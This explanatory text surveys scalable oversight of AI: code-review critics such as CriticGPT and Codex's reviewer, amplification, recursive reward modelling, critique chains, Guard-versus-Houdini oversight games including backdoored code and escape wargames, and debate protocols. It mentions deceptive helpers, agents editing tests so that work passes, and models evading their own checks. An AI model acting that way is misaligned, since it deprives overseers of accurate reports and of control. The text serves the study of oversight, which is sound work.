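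Planted bugs differ from the bugs that models produce on their own, so the researchers also used mistakes that contractors had already caught in ChatGPT's code. On these, contractors preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones 63% of the time. But these bugs were easier to find than average, because a person had already found them all. Neither set includes natural mistakes that everyone had missed. Training on planted bugs also taught one version of CriticGPT to omit kinds of error that were rare among them.

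CriticGPT raised trivial complaints and invented bugs much more often than people did. Critiques with more claims caught more real bugs but also included more false claims. To control this tradeoff, McAleese and colleagues generated 28 candidate critiques for each piece of code, added a bonus to each critique's reward-model score for every passage it flagged, and chose the critique with the highest total. A larger bonus produces more thorough critiques with more false claims.

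Contractors who started from CriticGPT's comments and could delete, edit or add to them wrote more thorough critiques than contractors working alone, and reported fewer invented bugs than CriticGPT did. They often deleted comments but less often added any, and their critiques were no more thorough than CriticGPT's own. They were mostly filtering out false alarms, so they were likely to miss any bug that CriticGPT had missed.

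The researchers also ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT training answers that a first reviewer had rated flawless, most of which did not involve code. When it reported a problem, a second person read the answer and the critique, and in 24% of cases agreed that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. When a second person re-rated such answers without critiques, 6% got similarly poor ratings. The two groups differ because CriticGPT chose which answers to flag, and some reviewers may have deferred to a persuasive critique. Still, CriticGPT seems to have directed reviewers to answers that deserved another look.

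To study the gap between detecting flaws and explaining them, McAleese and colleagues also trained separate models to detect whether someone had tampered with a program. In the 10% of cases where the largest detector was most confidently wrong, critics still caught the planted bug about 54% of the time. A detector's score is therefore a poor upper limit on what a critic can find.

In the most direct test of human judgement, critiques did not significantly help contractors choose between two solutions to a hard programming problem. One solution passed the problem's tests and the other failed, and contractors had 20 minutes to pick the one that passed and could not run any code. This was the least encouraging result, and it resembles that of the inconclusive experiment Leike describes. The researchers suspect the critic was at a disadvantage because finding the solutions had taken many attempts,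 while the critic had only one.

CriticGPT was meant to produce better labels and, through them, better models. Testing this would have required training one coding model on critic-assisted labels and another on labels made without the critic, which McAleese and colleagues considered too expensive. They assumed that catching more bugs leads to better training, but acknowledged that a critic could introduce consistent errors into the labels.

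### A reviewer for everyday coding

CriticGPT reviewed short pieces of code in isolation. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) describes its successor, a code reviewer that OpenAI trained as part of Codex, its coding agent. By October 2025, the reviewer was processing more than 100,000 pull requests a day from outside OpenAI.

Earlier automated reviewers usually saw only the diff, a list of the lines that a change adds or removes. The Codex reviewer can also search the whole repository and run code. Suppose a change makes a function return a time in milliseconds rather than seconds. The diff may look sensible even though a file outside the diff still expects seconds. A reviewer with access to the repository can find that file, run it and observe the failure. When OpenAI gave GPT-5 this access, it caught more critical problems and raised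 fewer false alarms than with the diff alone. Training specifically for code review improved it further.

OpenAI favoured precision (the share of a reviewer's comments that are correct) over recall. Trębacz and colleagues argue that developers will stop using a slow or noisy reviewer, so they accepted somewhat lower recall to get comments that people would trust.

They express the choice as a rule for when a comment is worth making. If P is the chance that the comment is correct, its expected value is

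P × (cost saved) − (cost of checking) − (1 − P) × (cost of a false alarm)

Suppose a correct comment saves 60 minutes of later work, every comment takes 5 minutes to check, and a false alarm wastes another 15. The comment breaks even when 60P − 5 − 15(1 − P) = 0, which gives P = 20/75, or about 27%. The break-even point depends heavily on how much a correct comment would save:

| Time saved if the comment is correct | Chance of being correct needed to break even |
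|---:|---:|
| 2 minutes | not worth making even if certain |
| 20 minutes | 57% |
| 60 minutes | 27% |
| 600 minutes | 3% |

These costs are invented, but they show why a good reviewer should ignore most typos and still mention a possible disaster that it thinks unlikely. The last row also exposes a difficulty. If only 3% of serious warnings were correct, developers would soon stop reading them, so each false alarm would do more harm than wasting 15 minutes. The rule can account for this only if the cost of a false alarm includes the damage to trust, which is hard to estimate. The rule also applies only to problems the reviewer has already found, so it cannot reveal how many the reviewer misses.

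Developers can adjust the balance through written instructions, from reporting only the most certain and serious problems to sharing as many findings as possible.

### Why training needs a different checker

OpenAI also uses automated checkers to train the models that write code, but Trębacz and colleagues argue against using one checker for both jobs. During training, nobody has to read each false alarm, so the checker can be oversensitive in order to catch as many mistakes as possible. It can also use extra information about the task, which removes the need to guess what the developer wanted.

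A deployed reviewer often has to guess, because it reads changes with incomplete specifications in projects with their own conventions. Each false alarm also takes up a person's time, so developers would probably ignore the oversensitive checker if OpenAI deployed it. Training a coding model against the deployed reviewer would carry a different risk. As the model learns to score well with the reviewer, it can become overly cautious or adopt a style the reviewer tends to approve, which is a form of overoptimisation.

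### What the Codex figures measure

The reviewer comments on 36% of pull requests that Codex wrote entirely in OpenAI's cloud service. Of those comments, 46% lead the author to change the code, compared with 53% of comments on human-written pull requests.

These percentages describe what authors did, which only roughly indicates whether the comments were correct. An author may make a harmless change to satisfy the reviewer, or ignore a real bug because the deadline is close. If we treat every change as a correct comment and everything else as a false alarm, 46% is well above the 27% break-even point in the example, and each comment saves about 14 minutes on average.

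The lower figure for Codex-written code could mean that the reviewer is less accurate there, or that people are less willing to revise code they didn't write. Trębacz and colleagues consider the reviewer similarly effective on Codex-written and human-written code. They watch the comparison because the writer and the reviewer are the same underlying model given different tasks, so the two might share blind spots, or the model might write code that slips past its own checks. They say they have no clean way to measure this directly.

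A more controlled experiment tested whether reviewing code can take less computation than writing it. The researchers took problems that an earlier reviewer had found and people had confirmed, then varied how much computation a new reviewer could use. With a small fraction of the tokens used to write the code, the new reviewer still caught a large share of the serious problems. But as its token limit shrank, its recall fell faster on model-written code than on human-written code. If that pattern holds more widely, the reviews that use the least computation will be weakest on model-written code, which most needs automated review.

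A test built from known bugs can measure how many of those bugs a reviewer finds, but not whether its other findings are correct. If the reviewer reports 12 problems and 8 match the list, the other 4 may be false alarms or real bugs that everyone had missed, and someone has to investigate each one. Better reviewers will tend to report more of these unmatched problems, so the list becomes less useful as reviewers improve. A high score also doesn't imply a low miss rate on all bugs, because the list omits any bug that both the earlier reviewer and the people checking it overlooked.

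OpenAI reports that fewer merged changes now need later bug fixes, though it gives no figures for the decline. Trębacz and colleagues warn that teams may start to treat a review without comments as a guarantee. This mistake is especially serious with a reviewer tuned for precision, because such a reviewer omits problems it rates as unlikely as well as those it never found.

### Several specialists and a coordinator

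*Orchestrating AI Code Review at scale* (2026) describes how Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, built its code reviewer from general-purpose models. Cloudflare first gave a model the diff and asked it to find bugs, but the model made vague suggestions and reported errors that didn't exist. In the replacement system, up to seven specialist reviewers check a change for problems in areas such as security, performance and documentation. A coordinator, usually a more capable model, then merges duplicate findings, drops those it classifies as speculative or wrong, and posts a single review. It can read the source code to check uncertain findings.

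OpenAI trained its reviewer to be selective, whereas Cloudflare relies on instructions and on the coordinator's filtering. The instructions give each specialist reviewer a list of things to ignore. The security reviewer, for instance, should skip theoretical risks that depend on unlikely conditions. Cloudflare says these exclusions were the most valuable part of the instructions, because developers who get many hypothetical warnings quickly learn to ignore them.

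The system approves a change that has only suggestions or an isolated warning, withdraws approval when several warnings suggest a pattern of risk, and blocks the change if it finds a critical problem. An engineer who needs to ship anyway can comment "break glass", which forces an approval and leaves a record.

Ordinary software decides how much review a change gets. A change of ten lines or fewer normally goes to one general reviewer and the coordinator, while a large change, or any change to a file whose name suggests security, goes to all the specialists. This saves money, since the smallest reviews cost $0.20 on average and full ones cost $1.68. But size is an imperfect guide to danger, because a one-line change to a configuration file can cause an outage and would get the lightest review if the file's name didn't suggest security.

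Between 10 March and 9 April 2026, the system carried out 131,246 reviews of 48,095 proposed changes. The median review took 3 minutes 39 seconds, and reviews produced about 1.2 findings on average. Engineers used the override on 0.6% of changes. This low rate is hard to interpret because a system that leans towards approval gives engineers little reason to override it. The share of blocked changes that engineers forced through would be more useful, but Cloudflare doesn't report how many changes the system blocked. It also doesn't report a miss rate or a false-alarm rate, so the figures show that the system is fast and cheap enough for daily use, but not how accurate it is.

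Adding specialists broadens the search but doesn't give the system the missing context. Cloudflare acknowledges that its reviewers struggle to judge whether a change suits the wider design and can't confirm that every system depending on a changed interface has been updated. They also miss some bugs that appear only when two operations happen in a particular order. These resemble the payment-system flaw described earlier, where each component looks correct in isolation. Several of the specialists also run on the same models, so their mistakes may overlap.

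One specialist checks changes against Cloudflare's written engineering standards. Reimann reports in *How Cloudflare enforces engineering standards using AI* that it flagged nearly 230,000 departures in about four months, and that almost 16,000 of them led the system to withhold approval. New standards are advisory at first, and the reviewer starts enforcing their mandatory requirements only after the people in charge of the standards separately decide that it should. This gives teams time to adapt and a chance to find badly worded rules before they block work.

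### What passing tests shows

Some of those standards can be checked without a model's judgement, and for these Reimann describes using linters, programs that scan code for forbidden patterns. A linter applies a rule the same way every time and responds in milliseconds, while the AI reviewer takes a couple of minutes.

Automated tests are also fixed checks, but they run the code. A test supplies an input and compares the result with what the programmer expected. A pass is strong evidence that the code works as expected for that input under those conditions, but it is often weak evidence about other cases.

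The "/safedir" function shows how weak a programmer's own tests can be. A programmer might write one test that opens "/safedir/report.txt" and another that confirms the function refuses "/etc/passwords.txt". ChatGPT's code would pass both. It fails only on a path such as "/safedir-old/passwords.txt", and a programmer who thought of that test would probably not have written the bug.

Testing every input is rarely possible. A function that takes two 32-bit numbers has about 18 billion billion possible inputs, and testing them all at a billion per second would take nearly 600 years. Programmers therefore choose inputs they think matter, and their choices reflect their understanding of the task. When an agent writes both the code and the tests, the same misunderstanding can end up in both. If the user wanted prices to include tax and the agent thought otherwise, every test may pass even though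 the shop charges the wrong amount.

Repeated attempts make a passing result less informative. Suppose only one in 1,000 attempts at a hard problem is correct, and the tests wrongly pass 1% of the incorrect ones. About 11 of the 1,000 attempts will pass, and only one of those will be correct. An agent that keeps rewriting its code until the tests pass can likewise end up with incorrect code that passes, especially if it can see the tests or edit them.

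Tests can also help train critics. Xie, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning*, trained a critic without human supervision to write feedback that helps another model correct its code. The critic raised pass rates on difficult programming benchmarks by up to 106.1% in relative terms. These pass rates don't show whether the critic also helps with faults that the tests don't cover.

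A reviewer that can run code can combine the two kinds of check. It can write a test that tries to open a file in "/safedir-old" and show that the "/safedir" function allows it. A person can then confirm the bug in seconds without trusting the reviewer's reasoning. The developer can keep the test, which will catch the bug without a model if an agent reintroduces it months later.

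## Overseers that are themselves overseen

A model that reviews an agent's work also makes mistakes, so someone has to check its reviews. In *Counsel* (2026), people graded AI judges' criticisms of agents' work. One judge, GPT-OSS-120B, had a precision of 60% on coding tasks and 58% on simulated retail customer service, meaning the graders rejected roughly two in five of its criticisms.

People could grade those criticisms because they could still follow the work. On harder work they would need help with the grading too, and the helper would also need checking. Two proposals from 2018 turn this regress into a training method in which each model that people have come to trust helps them supervise a more capable one.

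### Iterated amplification

*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) starts with a person and a model that answers questions. The person splits a question that is too big to answer alone into smaller ones, gives each to a copy of the model and combines the answers. The model then learns to predict the combined answer directly from the original question. After that, its copies can help the person with a bigger question.

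*An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) describes a method that repeatedly trains a model M to imitate Amp(M), which is a person answering questions with access to M. Each improvement in M also improves Amp(M), so the target stays ahead of M. In one variant, Amp(M) also inspects M during training, so the overseer is a person helped by the model being inspected.

Christiano and colleagues give the example of choosing between two designs for a public transport system. We can follow it through three levels:

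1. The person estimates what each design would cost to build by looking at similar projects, and the model learns to make such estimates.
2. The person asks the model about construction, maintenance and disruption to the city, then combines the answers into a total cost. The model learns to give the total directly.
3. The person asks copies of the model about total cost, usefulness and risks, and decides which design is better. The model learns to make that comparison too.

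At the third level, the person reads only a handful of answers, not the detail behind them. They apply their own values when combining the answers, for example in deciding how much disruption a faster journey is worth. No outside score determines which design is better, so the model has to learn what people value from these decisions.

Christiano and colleagues tested the training method on five toy problems, with a hand-written program in place of the person. In one, the model is given a fixed way of shuffling 64 items and must work out where an item ends up after up to 63 shuffles. The program splits a question about 20 shuffles into two smaller ones, first where the item is after 10 shuffles, then where an item starting from that position would be after 10 more.

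The model learned all five tasks almost as fast as one trained on correct answers, though it used about twice the computation per question. It also needed far less supervision. Training on correct answers took tens of millions of examples, whereas amplification called on the program only 6,000 to 24,000 times per task, because another model learned to imitate how the program split questions and combined answers. Accuracy fell slightly with each added level of depth, since a deeper question depends on several correct answers from the level below. The researchers acknowledge that these results don't show whether people can split real problems.

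### Recursive reward modelling

*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) uses helpers to help a person judge finished work, rather than to supply parts of the answer as in amplification. People train the first agent, A₁, with ordinary reward modelling. A₁ then helps them evaluate the work of A₂, and their assisted judgements train A₂'s reward model. A₂ helps them evaluate A₃, and so on.

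One of their examples is an agent that writes fantasy novels. Reading a whole novel for every judgement would take far too long, so a helper summarises the plot, describes how the characters develop and checks the grammar. If we add a level beneath that helper, the three levels might look like this:

1. A₁ learns to summarise single chapters. People can read a chapter and judge the summary themselves.
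2. A₂ learns to report on whole novels. People judge its reports with the help of A₁'s chapter summaries.
3. A₃ learns to write novels. People judge them with the help of A₂'s reports.

The model in the transport example copies answers that the person and the helpers produced together. The novel-writing agent only has to write something they recognise as good, so its work may be better than anything they could have written. But every level of that approach trains against a learned score, which risks overoptimisation.

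Leike and colleagues compare the arrangement to a logical statement of the form "there is an x such that, for every y, the condition holds". For the payment system described earlier, x would be a design and y a possible flaw. The agent proposes a design, the helper looks for its worst flaw, and the person checks only whether that flaw is real. Each further level adds another "there is" or "for every", which extends the method to harder problems. But the person can conclude that a design has no flaws only if the helper reliably finds one whenever one exists.

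### What has to hold at every level

For amplification to work, a person working with several copies of the model must do better than one copy alone. The improvement can be small and inefficient. Christiano and colleagues argue that the model still has something to learn from if ten copies together do 10% better than one. The training questions must also include the smaller questions that people ask the copies along the way, or the copies will be answering kinds of questions they were not trained on.

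Recursive reward modelling requires each helper's task to be simpler and narrower than the task it helps to judge, and judging to be easier than producing. A bare yes-or-no answer breaks the second condition, because checking it can take as much work as answering the question. Leike and colleagues suggest also asking for an explanation, which is usually easier to evaluate.

The evaluation also has to cover everything that matters. If nobody checks whether the novel copies an existing book, the agent may learn to plagiarise. Leike and colleagues propose having one agent list the aspects to check and another look for omissions, although both could miss the same aspect.

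Even a complete list can hide a conflict between its parts, as in the payment system. The cost estimate for a transport design may be based on the main station closing for two years, and the passenger forecast on it staying open, while the person who combines them sees neither assumption. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) notes that splitting work into smaller tasks can lose context in this way, and treats which tasks can usefully be split as an open question.

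Both proposals also depend on how the models behave when people cannot check them. *AI Alignment* (2023), a survey, adds the condition that people must be able to prevent deception in the reward model as well as in the agent. A deceptive helper could report accurately throughout its own training and mislead people later, when they rely on it to judge the next agent.

If every condition held, the argument for trusting the last agent would resemble a proof by induction: people judged the first agent directly, and each trustworthy agent makes the next one trustworthy. But induction needs every step to hold exactly, and learned models are only approximately right. Leike and colleagues therefore require errors to stay bounded. They leave open whether a helper's small mistakes grow in the next agent or whether training can reduce them.

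### Critiques of critiques

If judging work is easier than producing it, judging a criticism of the work might be easier still. Wen, Lou and colleagues argue in *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (2025, revised January 2026) that judging keeps getting easier with each further level of criticism. For example, the first critic of a long proof has to find the steps that matter, while the next critic can start from those steps.

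The experiments used multiple-choice questions. At the first level, people answered the questions. Critics read two of those answers, with the reasoning, and then answered the question themselves. People at the next level also read two critiques before answering. The first experiment involved 32 graduates and 64 questions in each of five subjects.

| Subject | Answer | Critique | Critique of a critique | Best vote for equal effort |
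|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| English exam | 49.1% | 58.1% | 60.9% | 60.8% |
| School mathematics | 66.3% | 82.5% | 90.6% | 86.6% |
| Chinese reading | 71.6% | 78.7% | 84.4% | 84.4% |
| Figure puzzles | 65.0% | 75.0% | 79.7% | 78.1% |
| Civil service exam | 69.7% | 84.4% | 85.9% | 84.9% |

Accuracy rose at every level. The time each person spent fell in four subjects and rose by about a minute in mathematics. It fell most sharply in Chinese reading, from about 18 minutes to 10.

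But a critique of a critique draws on five pieces of work: two answers, two critiques and the final verdict. The last column therefore gives the better of two majority votes that take about the same effort, one among five answers and the other among three critiques. The second layer of criticism beat that vote by 4 points in mathematics and by less than 2 points in three other subjects, and matched it in Chinese reading. One question is worth about 1.6 points, so voting achieves most of the improvement. A third layer, tried in two subjects, beat the best equal-effort vote by 3.9 points in English and 2.6 in mathematics, or two to three questions.

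In the second experiment, people judged the work of two Qwen2.5 models, with 7 and 72 billion parameters, on questions that the models answered better than the people did. The models wrote the answers and the lower levels of criticism, and a person gave the final verdict.

| Task and model | Person alone | Person judging answers | Person judging critiques | Person judging critiques of critiques | Model alone, best level |
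|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Mathematics, 7B | 43.8% | 53.1% | 56.3% | 54.7% | 50.8% |
| Mathematics, 72B | 43.8% | 68.8% | 70.3% | 65.6% | 64.1% |
| English, 7B | 34.4% | 59.4% | 67.2% | 64.1% | 64.8% |
| English, 72B | 34.4% | 67.2% | 64.1% | 71.9% | 68.0% |

People did much better with the models' work than without it, and usually better than the models alone. Accuracy mostly stopped improving after people judged critiques. With one more level, it fell by one to three questions in three of the four settings and rose by five in the other. Changes that small may be due to chance. Twice, people scored below the model output they were judging. The comparison also lacks an equal-effort vote, so it doesn't show how much of the benefit came from the critiques. Working alone, people took 22 to 23 minutes per question, compared with 15 to 25 minutes when judging the models' work, so the help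 improved their accuracy more reliably than it saved time.

When models did all the work, Wen and colleagues found that the gains from critiquing first answers nearly vanished across five benchmarks. They then looked only at questions where the model's first answers were right less than 70% of the time. On those questions in the MATH benchmark, Qwen2.5 14B's accuracy rose from 31.7% to 34.6% with one level of criticism and to 35.9% after two more. Selecting questions with poor first answers also makes any later attempt look better than it is.

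Qwen2.5 14B answered correctly at least 97% of the time when both inputs to a critique were right, 52% to 56% of the time when only one was right, and only 1% to 2% of the time when both were wrong. Further levels of critique did not improve these results.

### Rating the overseer and the overseen

Engels and three co-authors ask how far ahead a model can be before oversight fails. They set up contests between a Guard, which oversees, and a Houdini, which tries to defeat the oversight. Every model plays both roles and gets an Elo rating for each. The Guard's chance of winning is

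P = 1 / [1 + 10^((H − G)/400)]

where G is the Guard's rating and H the Houdini's.

The researchers compared these ratings with each model's general ability, as measured by Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on which of two models gave the better answer. They expected a model's rating in a game to stay flat until it was capable enough to play, then rise with general ability, and flatten again once it played perfectly. Models that wrote programs to play a simple counting game broadly followed this pattern. The researchers then tested models on four games that more closely resemble oversight.

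| Game | What the Guard has to do | Success at a 400-point gap in general ability |
|---|---|---:|
| Mafia | Identify a hidden attacker among the players | 13.5% |
| Debate | Pick the correct side after hearing two debaters | 51.7% |
| Backdoor code | Spot a hidden fault in a program that passes its tests | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping a fictional company | 9.4% |

These rates already assume the best number of levels for each game. A judge who guesses wins half of all debates, so 51.7% is barely better than chance.

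In three of the games, greater general ability helped Guards more than Houdinis, which is encouraging for oversight by strong models. In the backdoor code game it helped Houdinis more, but only because stronger models more often wrote a working backdoor. Their working backdoors were no harder to detect than those of weaker models.

The best number of levels reflects a trade-off. A Guard can oversee a much stronger model directly, or it can oversee a slightly stronger one, which then becomes the Guard for the next. Smaller gaps make each contest easier, but every contest has to succeed. In the simplest case, where both ratings rise point for point with general ability, the chance of success over n levels is

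P(n) = {1 / [1 + 10^((D/n − A)/400)]}ⁿ

Here D is the total gap in general ability, and A is the Guard's advantage over a Houdini of equal ability. The formula gives these results for an advantage of 400 points:

| Levels | Total gap of 400 points | Total gap of 800 points |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 50.0% | 9.1% |
| 2 | 57.7% | 25.0% |
| 3 | 55.7% | 31.9% |
| 4 | 52.0% | 33.3% |
| 5 | 47.9% | 32.6% |

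A wider ability gap calls for more levels of oversight, but the best achievable success rate still falls. Engels et al. prove that a single level is always best if the Guard has no advantage at equal ability. Over a 400-point gap, for example, one level then succeeds 9.1% of the time and two levels succeed 5.8% of the time.

The games only loosely resemble real supervision. The tested models spanned only 274 points of general ability, so the figures for a 400-point gap are extrapolated from the fitted lines. The researchers ran single contests and multiplied the fitted probabilities, and no overseen model ever became the next overseer. They told the Houdinis to deceive, and a third model decided whether the AI in the wargame had escaped.

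The success rates also apply only to a model that is trying to defeat its overseer. Engels et al. suggest that more realistic games could yield an estimate of the probability that powerful AI escapes human control. Such an estimate would also require knowing how often models try to defeat their overseers.

### Compounding and correction

One simple argument against long chains of overseers is that their success rates multiply. If each of five levels preserves a correct judgement 95% of the time, and the levels fail independently, the judgement passes through all five intact with probability 0.95⁵, or about 77%. With ten levels, the probability falls to about 60%. To keep it at 95% over five levels, each level would have to preserve correct judgements about 99% of the time.

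Repeating the whole process compounds the risk in the same way. If oversight has a 1% chance of failing irreversibly with each new generation of models, the chance of having avoided failure drops to half after about 69 generations.

The reply is that a level can also correct mistakes from the level below, whereas the 77% figure assumes that a wrong judgement stays wrong. Let a be the chance that a level preserves a correct judgement, and r the chance that it corrects a wrong one. If a share c of judgements is correct now, the share after the next level is

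ac + r(1 − c)

As levels accumulate, this share approaches r/(1 − a + r). The table uses a = 95% and starts with every judgement correct.

| Chance of correcting a wrong judgement | Correct after five levels | Correct after very many levels |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0% | 77% | 0% |
| 1.3% | 78% | 21% |
| 20% | 85% | 80% |
| 50% | 91% | 91% |

Frequent correction stops the decline. But at the highest level of criticism, Qwen2.5 14B recovered from two wrong inputs 1.3% of the time, and correction that rare makes almost no difference over five levels.

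To correct more errors, a level of oversight usually needs evidence that the level below lacked or ignored. In one toy problem from Christiano and colleagues, the task is to find the shortest route between two points on a network. When the model proposes the next stop, a program checks whether a link to that stop exists. If it doesn't, the program returns a question mark instead of passing the error upwards. A code reviewer that runs a test has a similar advantage over one that only reads another reviewer's comments.

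An overseer also has to object when something is wrong. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), critics endorsed between 22% and 53% of wrong answers, depending on which models were paired, and objected to 1% to 16% of correct ones. An overseer that agrees this readily passes on many of the errors it receives.

Finally, the levels have to make different mistakes. Leike and colleagues suggest using ensembles and training agents to look for errors, but agents that all come from the same base model may miss the same errors.

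### Tests of longer chains

As of 2026, few experiments have tested more than one level of oversight. In *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026), for instance, a weak model's critiques guide the training of a stronger one, with no further level. For production agents, Syed and colleagues consider it too early to rank recursive reward modelling against debate or against reward models that score each step of an agent's reasoning.

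*Trust Functions* (2026) tests a longer chain. A model with 0.6 billion parameters labels training examples from strategy games for a larger model, which labels examples for the next, up to one with 14 billion parameters. When all the labels were used, the largest model scored 39.1, only one point more than when it trained directly on the smallest model's labels. When a learned filter selected which labels to trust at each step, it scored 48.2, higher than it did with correct labels and the same training budget.

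The chain helped once something removed errors between levels, which supports the reply to the compounding argument. But these teachers were weak rather than deceptive, and a filter that catches a weak model's mistakes may not catch labels designed to mislead.

Another way to limit errors is to measure every generation against something outside the chain. In *The Last Remote Sensing Model Built by Humans?* (2026), an AI agent started with six labelled satellite images and trained eight generations of models, each learning partly from labels that an earlier model had produced. A verifier that the agent could query but not inspect scored the models, and the agent used the best one so far as the next teacher. The score, which measures the overlap between predicted and true areas, rose from 56.7 to 61.9. Few tasks that need scalable oversight have a verifier like this.

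*Recursive Collective Intelligence* (2026) also puts a check between generations, here generations of agent groups that train on their own work. It warns that noisy evaluation can let through a generation that is no better than the last, and that each generation may learn less than the one before. On planning tasks, a simulator tests whether a plan works. On another benchmark, four copies of the base model are shown all the facts, and the check accepts an answer if it matches the one that at least three of them give. If those copies share a misconception, the check will accept the wrong answer and the next generation will train on it.

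## Debate between models and what has been proved about it

In debate, two models argue for different answers to a question, and a judge decides which argued better. One model's gain is the other's loss, so each has a direct incentive to find faults in the other's argument. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed training models this way on questions that people cannot judge directly. Debate has the most developed theory of the methods that use models to oversee models, with theorems about how much computation the debaters need and how little of an argument a person has to check.

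### How the game works

In a debate, two models see a question and state their answers. They then take turns making short statements up to a fixed limit, and a person decides which gave the most true and useful information. The models learn by playing against each other, as Go programs do. After training, a model can answer without a debate, since training has already favoured answers that win debates. A reward model can judge most of the training debates, so people need to judge only a sample.

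Suppose two models debate where a user should go on holiday. One recommends Alaska and the other Bali. Bali sounds warmer, so a judge who heard nothing more would choose it. The first model then points out that the user's passport won't arrive in time, and the second replies that an expedited one takes only two weeks. Each statement could reverse the verdict, so the debate should continue until one side has nothing left to say that would change the judge's mind.

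In code review, a debate can reduce a large question to a small one. In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) imagine one model writing a big pull request and another attacking it. The attacker claims that a function returns the wrong value on a certain input. The author traces the function step by step, and the attacker disputes one step, a call to a software library. The author cites the library's documentation, and the attacker replies that the production system runs a different version. A person can check the version in a minute without understanding the rest of the pull request.

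Debate depends on the claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. Irving and colleagues treat this as an empirical question to be tested separately in each setting.

### One check for a large argument

A debate over how many primes are below 16 shows how a single check can settle a much larger argument. There are six (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13), but suppose Alice, the first debater, says there are seven. The rules require her to split the range in half and give a count for each half. Bob, the second debater, picks the half he disputes, and Alice has to split that half too.

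| Range in dispute | Alice's total | Her count for the lower half | Her count for the upper half | Bob disputes |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---|
| 0 to 15 | 7 | 4 | 3 | 8 to 15 |
| 8 to 15 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 12 to 15 |
| 12 to 15 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 14 to 15 |
| 14 to 15 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 15 |

The judge confirms that each pair of counts adds up to the total above it, then checks whether 15 is prime. It isn't, so Alice loses. Wherever she put the extra prime, her two counts at each stage had to add up to a false total, so at least one of them was false. If she had told the truth, Bob could only have led the debate to a true claim, and he would have lost.

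With a million numbers, the debate would take 20 splits, and the judge would still check only whether one number is prime. The full argument is a tree with a million branches, but the debate follows one path through it. That path is good evidence about the whole tree only if both debaters choose well. Irving and colleagues compare debate to a game of Go between two professionals. An amateur can't evaluate the moves but can count the score at the end, and the winner is probably the better player.

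### What optimal play would achieve

The 2018 paper's main theorem describes which problems a debate can settle if the judge is a fast algorithm, meaning one whose running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length. Without a debate, such a judge can check a proposed solution only if it comes with a short proof. A debate lets the judge decide any problem in the class PSPACE, which contains every problem a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, even if solving it takes exponentially long. One example is perfect play in Go with a limit on the number of turns. The number of statements in the debate must also stay within a fixed power of the question's length.

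The theorem assumes optimal play, meaning that both debaters always find the best possible statement, however much computation that takes. In the counting game, Bob has to know the true count for whichever half he is offered. That is easy for numbers below 16, but no known method would let him do it in a reasonable time for numbers hundreds of digits long.

A later paper, *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026), counts how many bits of the debate a judge has to inspect to decide a yes-or-no question correctly. For a question n bits long, a number of bits proportional to log n is enough for essentially the same class of problems, so doubling the length of the question adds only a fixed amount of reading.

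Irving and colleagues ran one small experiment, in which the judge was an image classifier that saw only a few pixels of a handwritten digit. When two debaters competed to convince it by revealing pixels, its accuracy rose from 59.4% to 88.9% with six pixels, and from 48.2% to 85.2% with four. The debaters could choose which pixels to reveal but couldn't falsify them, which made lying much harder than it is in a verbal debate.

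### Flaws that neither side can find

In 2020, after tests of the debate game with human debaters and judges, Beth Barnes reported that a dishonest debater can often build an argument with a fatal error that is very hard to locate. Researchers call this an obfuscated argument. Her post, available in audio as BlueDot Narrated's *Debate Update*, offered no fix for the problem and warned that amplification might have the same weakness.

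For example, in a variation on the counting game, x is the product of two very large primes. Both debaters know that x is not prime, because a quick test can show this without finding its factors. Alice nevertheless claims that x is prime. She divides the numbers between 1 and x into ten ranges and claims of each range that it contains no factor of x. Bob knows that at least one of these claims is false, but neither he nor Alice knows which, because finding out would require factoring x, and no known method can do that in a reasonable time.

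If Bob guesses, he will probably pick a range with no factor in it, and Alice will win. If each round has ten claims, one of them false, his chance of picking the false claim in all six rounds is one in a million. He could say that the error must be somewhere, but a dishonest Bob could say the same about a sound argument, so the judge needs some way to tell the two cases apart.

A flaw in a large program is similarly hidden if, like the one in the payment system, it lies in a combination of components that neither model can identify.

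### Writing out the whole argument

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) avoids the problem by requiring Alice to write out every step. Bob names a step he thinks is wrong, and the judge checks only that one. Because each step depends on a few earlier ones, Bob can go through them in order and find the error himself. The false argument about x no longer works, because Alice would have to write a line for every possible factor and could never finish.

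The method is "doubly efficient" because it limits the work of both the honest debater and the judge. The honest debater needs little more computation than it would take to solve the problem, and wins even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. If people always give the same answer to the same question, the number of human judgements a debate requires does not grow with the size of the problem. A longer contract, for example, would not require a person to read more sentences. The protocol also uses cross-examination, in which questions go to copies of a debater that have not seen the earlier exchange and so can't adapt their answers to it.

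People disagree, so a second theorem covers judgements that vary. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether caffeine helps students learn, and Alice reviews the published studies. When she calls a study flawed, she must also predict what share of people would agree, say three quarters. Alice and Bob then each supply a random number, and the two numbers together determine whether the review leaves the study out as flawed, so neither of them controls the outcome. If Bob thinks the prediction is wrong, he stops the debate, and people judge that study. Alice wins if the share who agree with her is close enough to three quarters.

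The number of human judgements now depends on how sensitive the conclusion is to small errors. Let K be a number such that shifting the probability of every human judgement by at most δ shifts the probability of the final answer by less than Kδ. The debate then needs a number of judgements proportional to K². For an argument with T steps, K can be as large as T, and the method saves human effort only if K grows more slowly than √T. Ignoring constants, K would have to be well below 100 for the method to save effort on an argument of 10,000 steps.

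The constants are also large. Even with K = 1, the judge has to tell whether Alice's prediction is off by 1/600, which in the published protocol takes millions of judgements of the disputed step. The constants differ in a computer-checked version of the proof, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues advise readers to trust that version. A single debate also guarantees the honest side only a 60% chance of winning, so the judge would have to repeat it and take the majority result.

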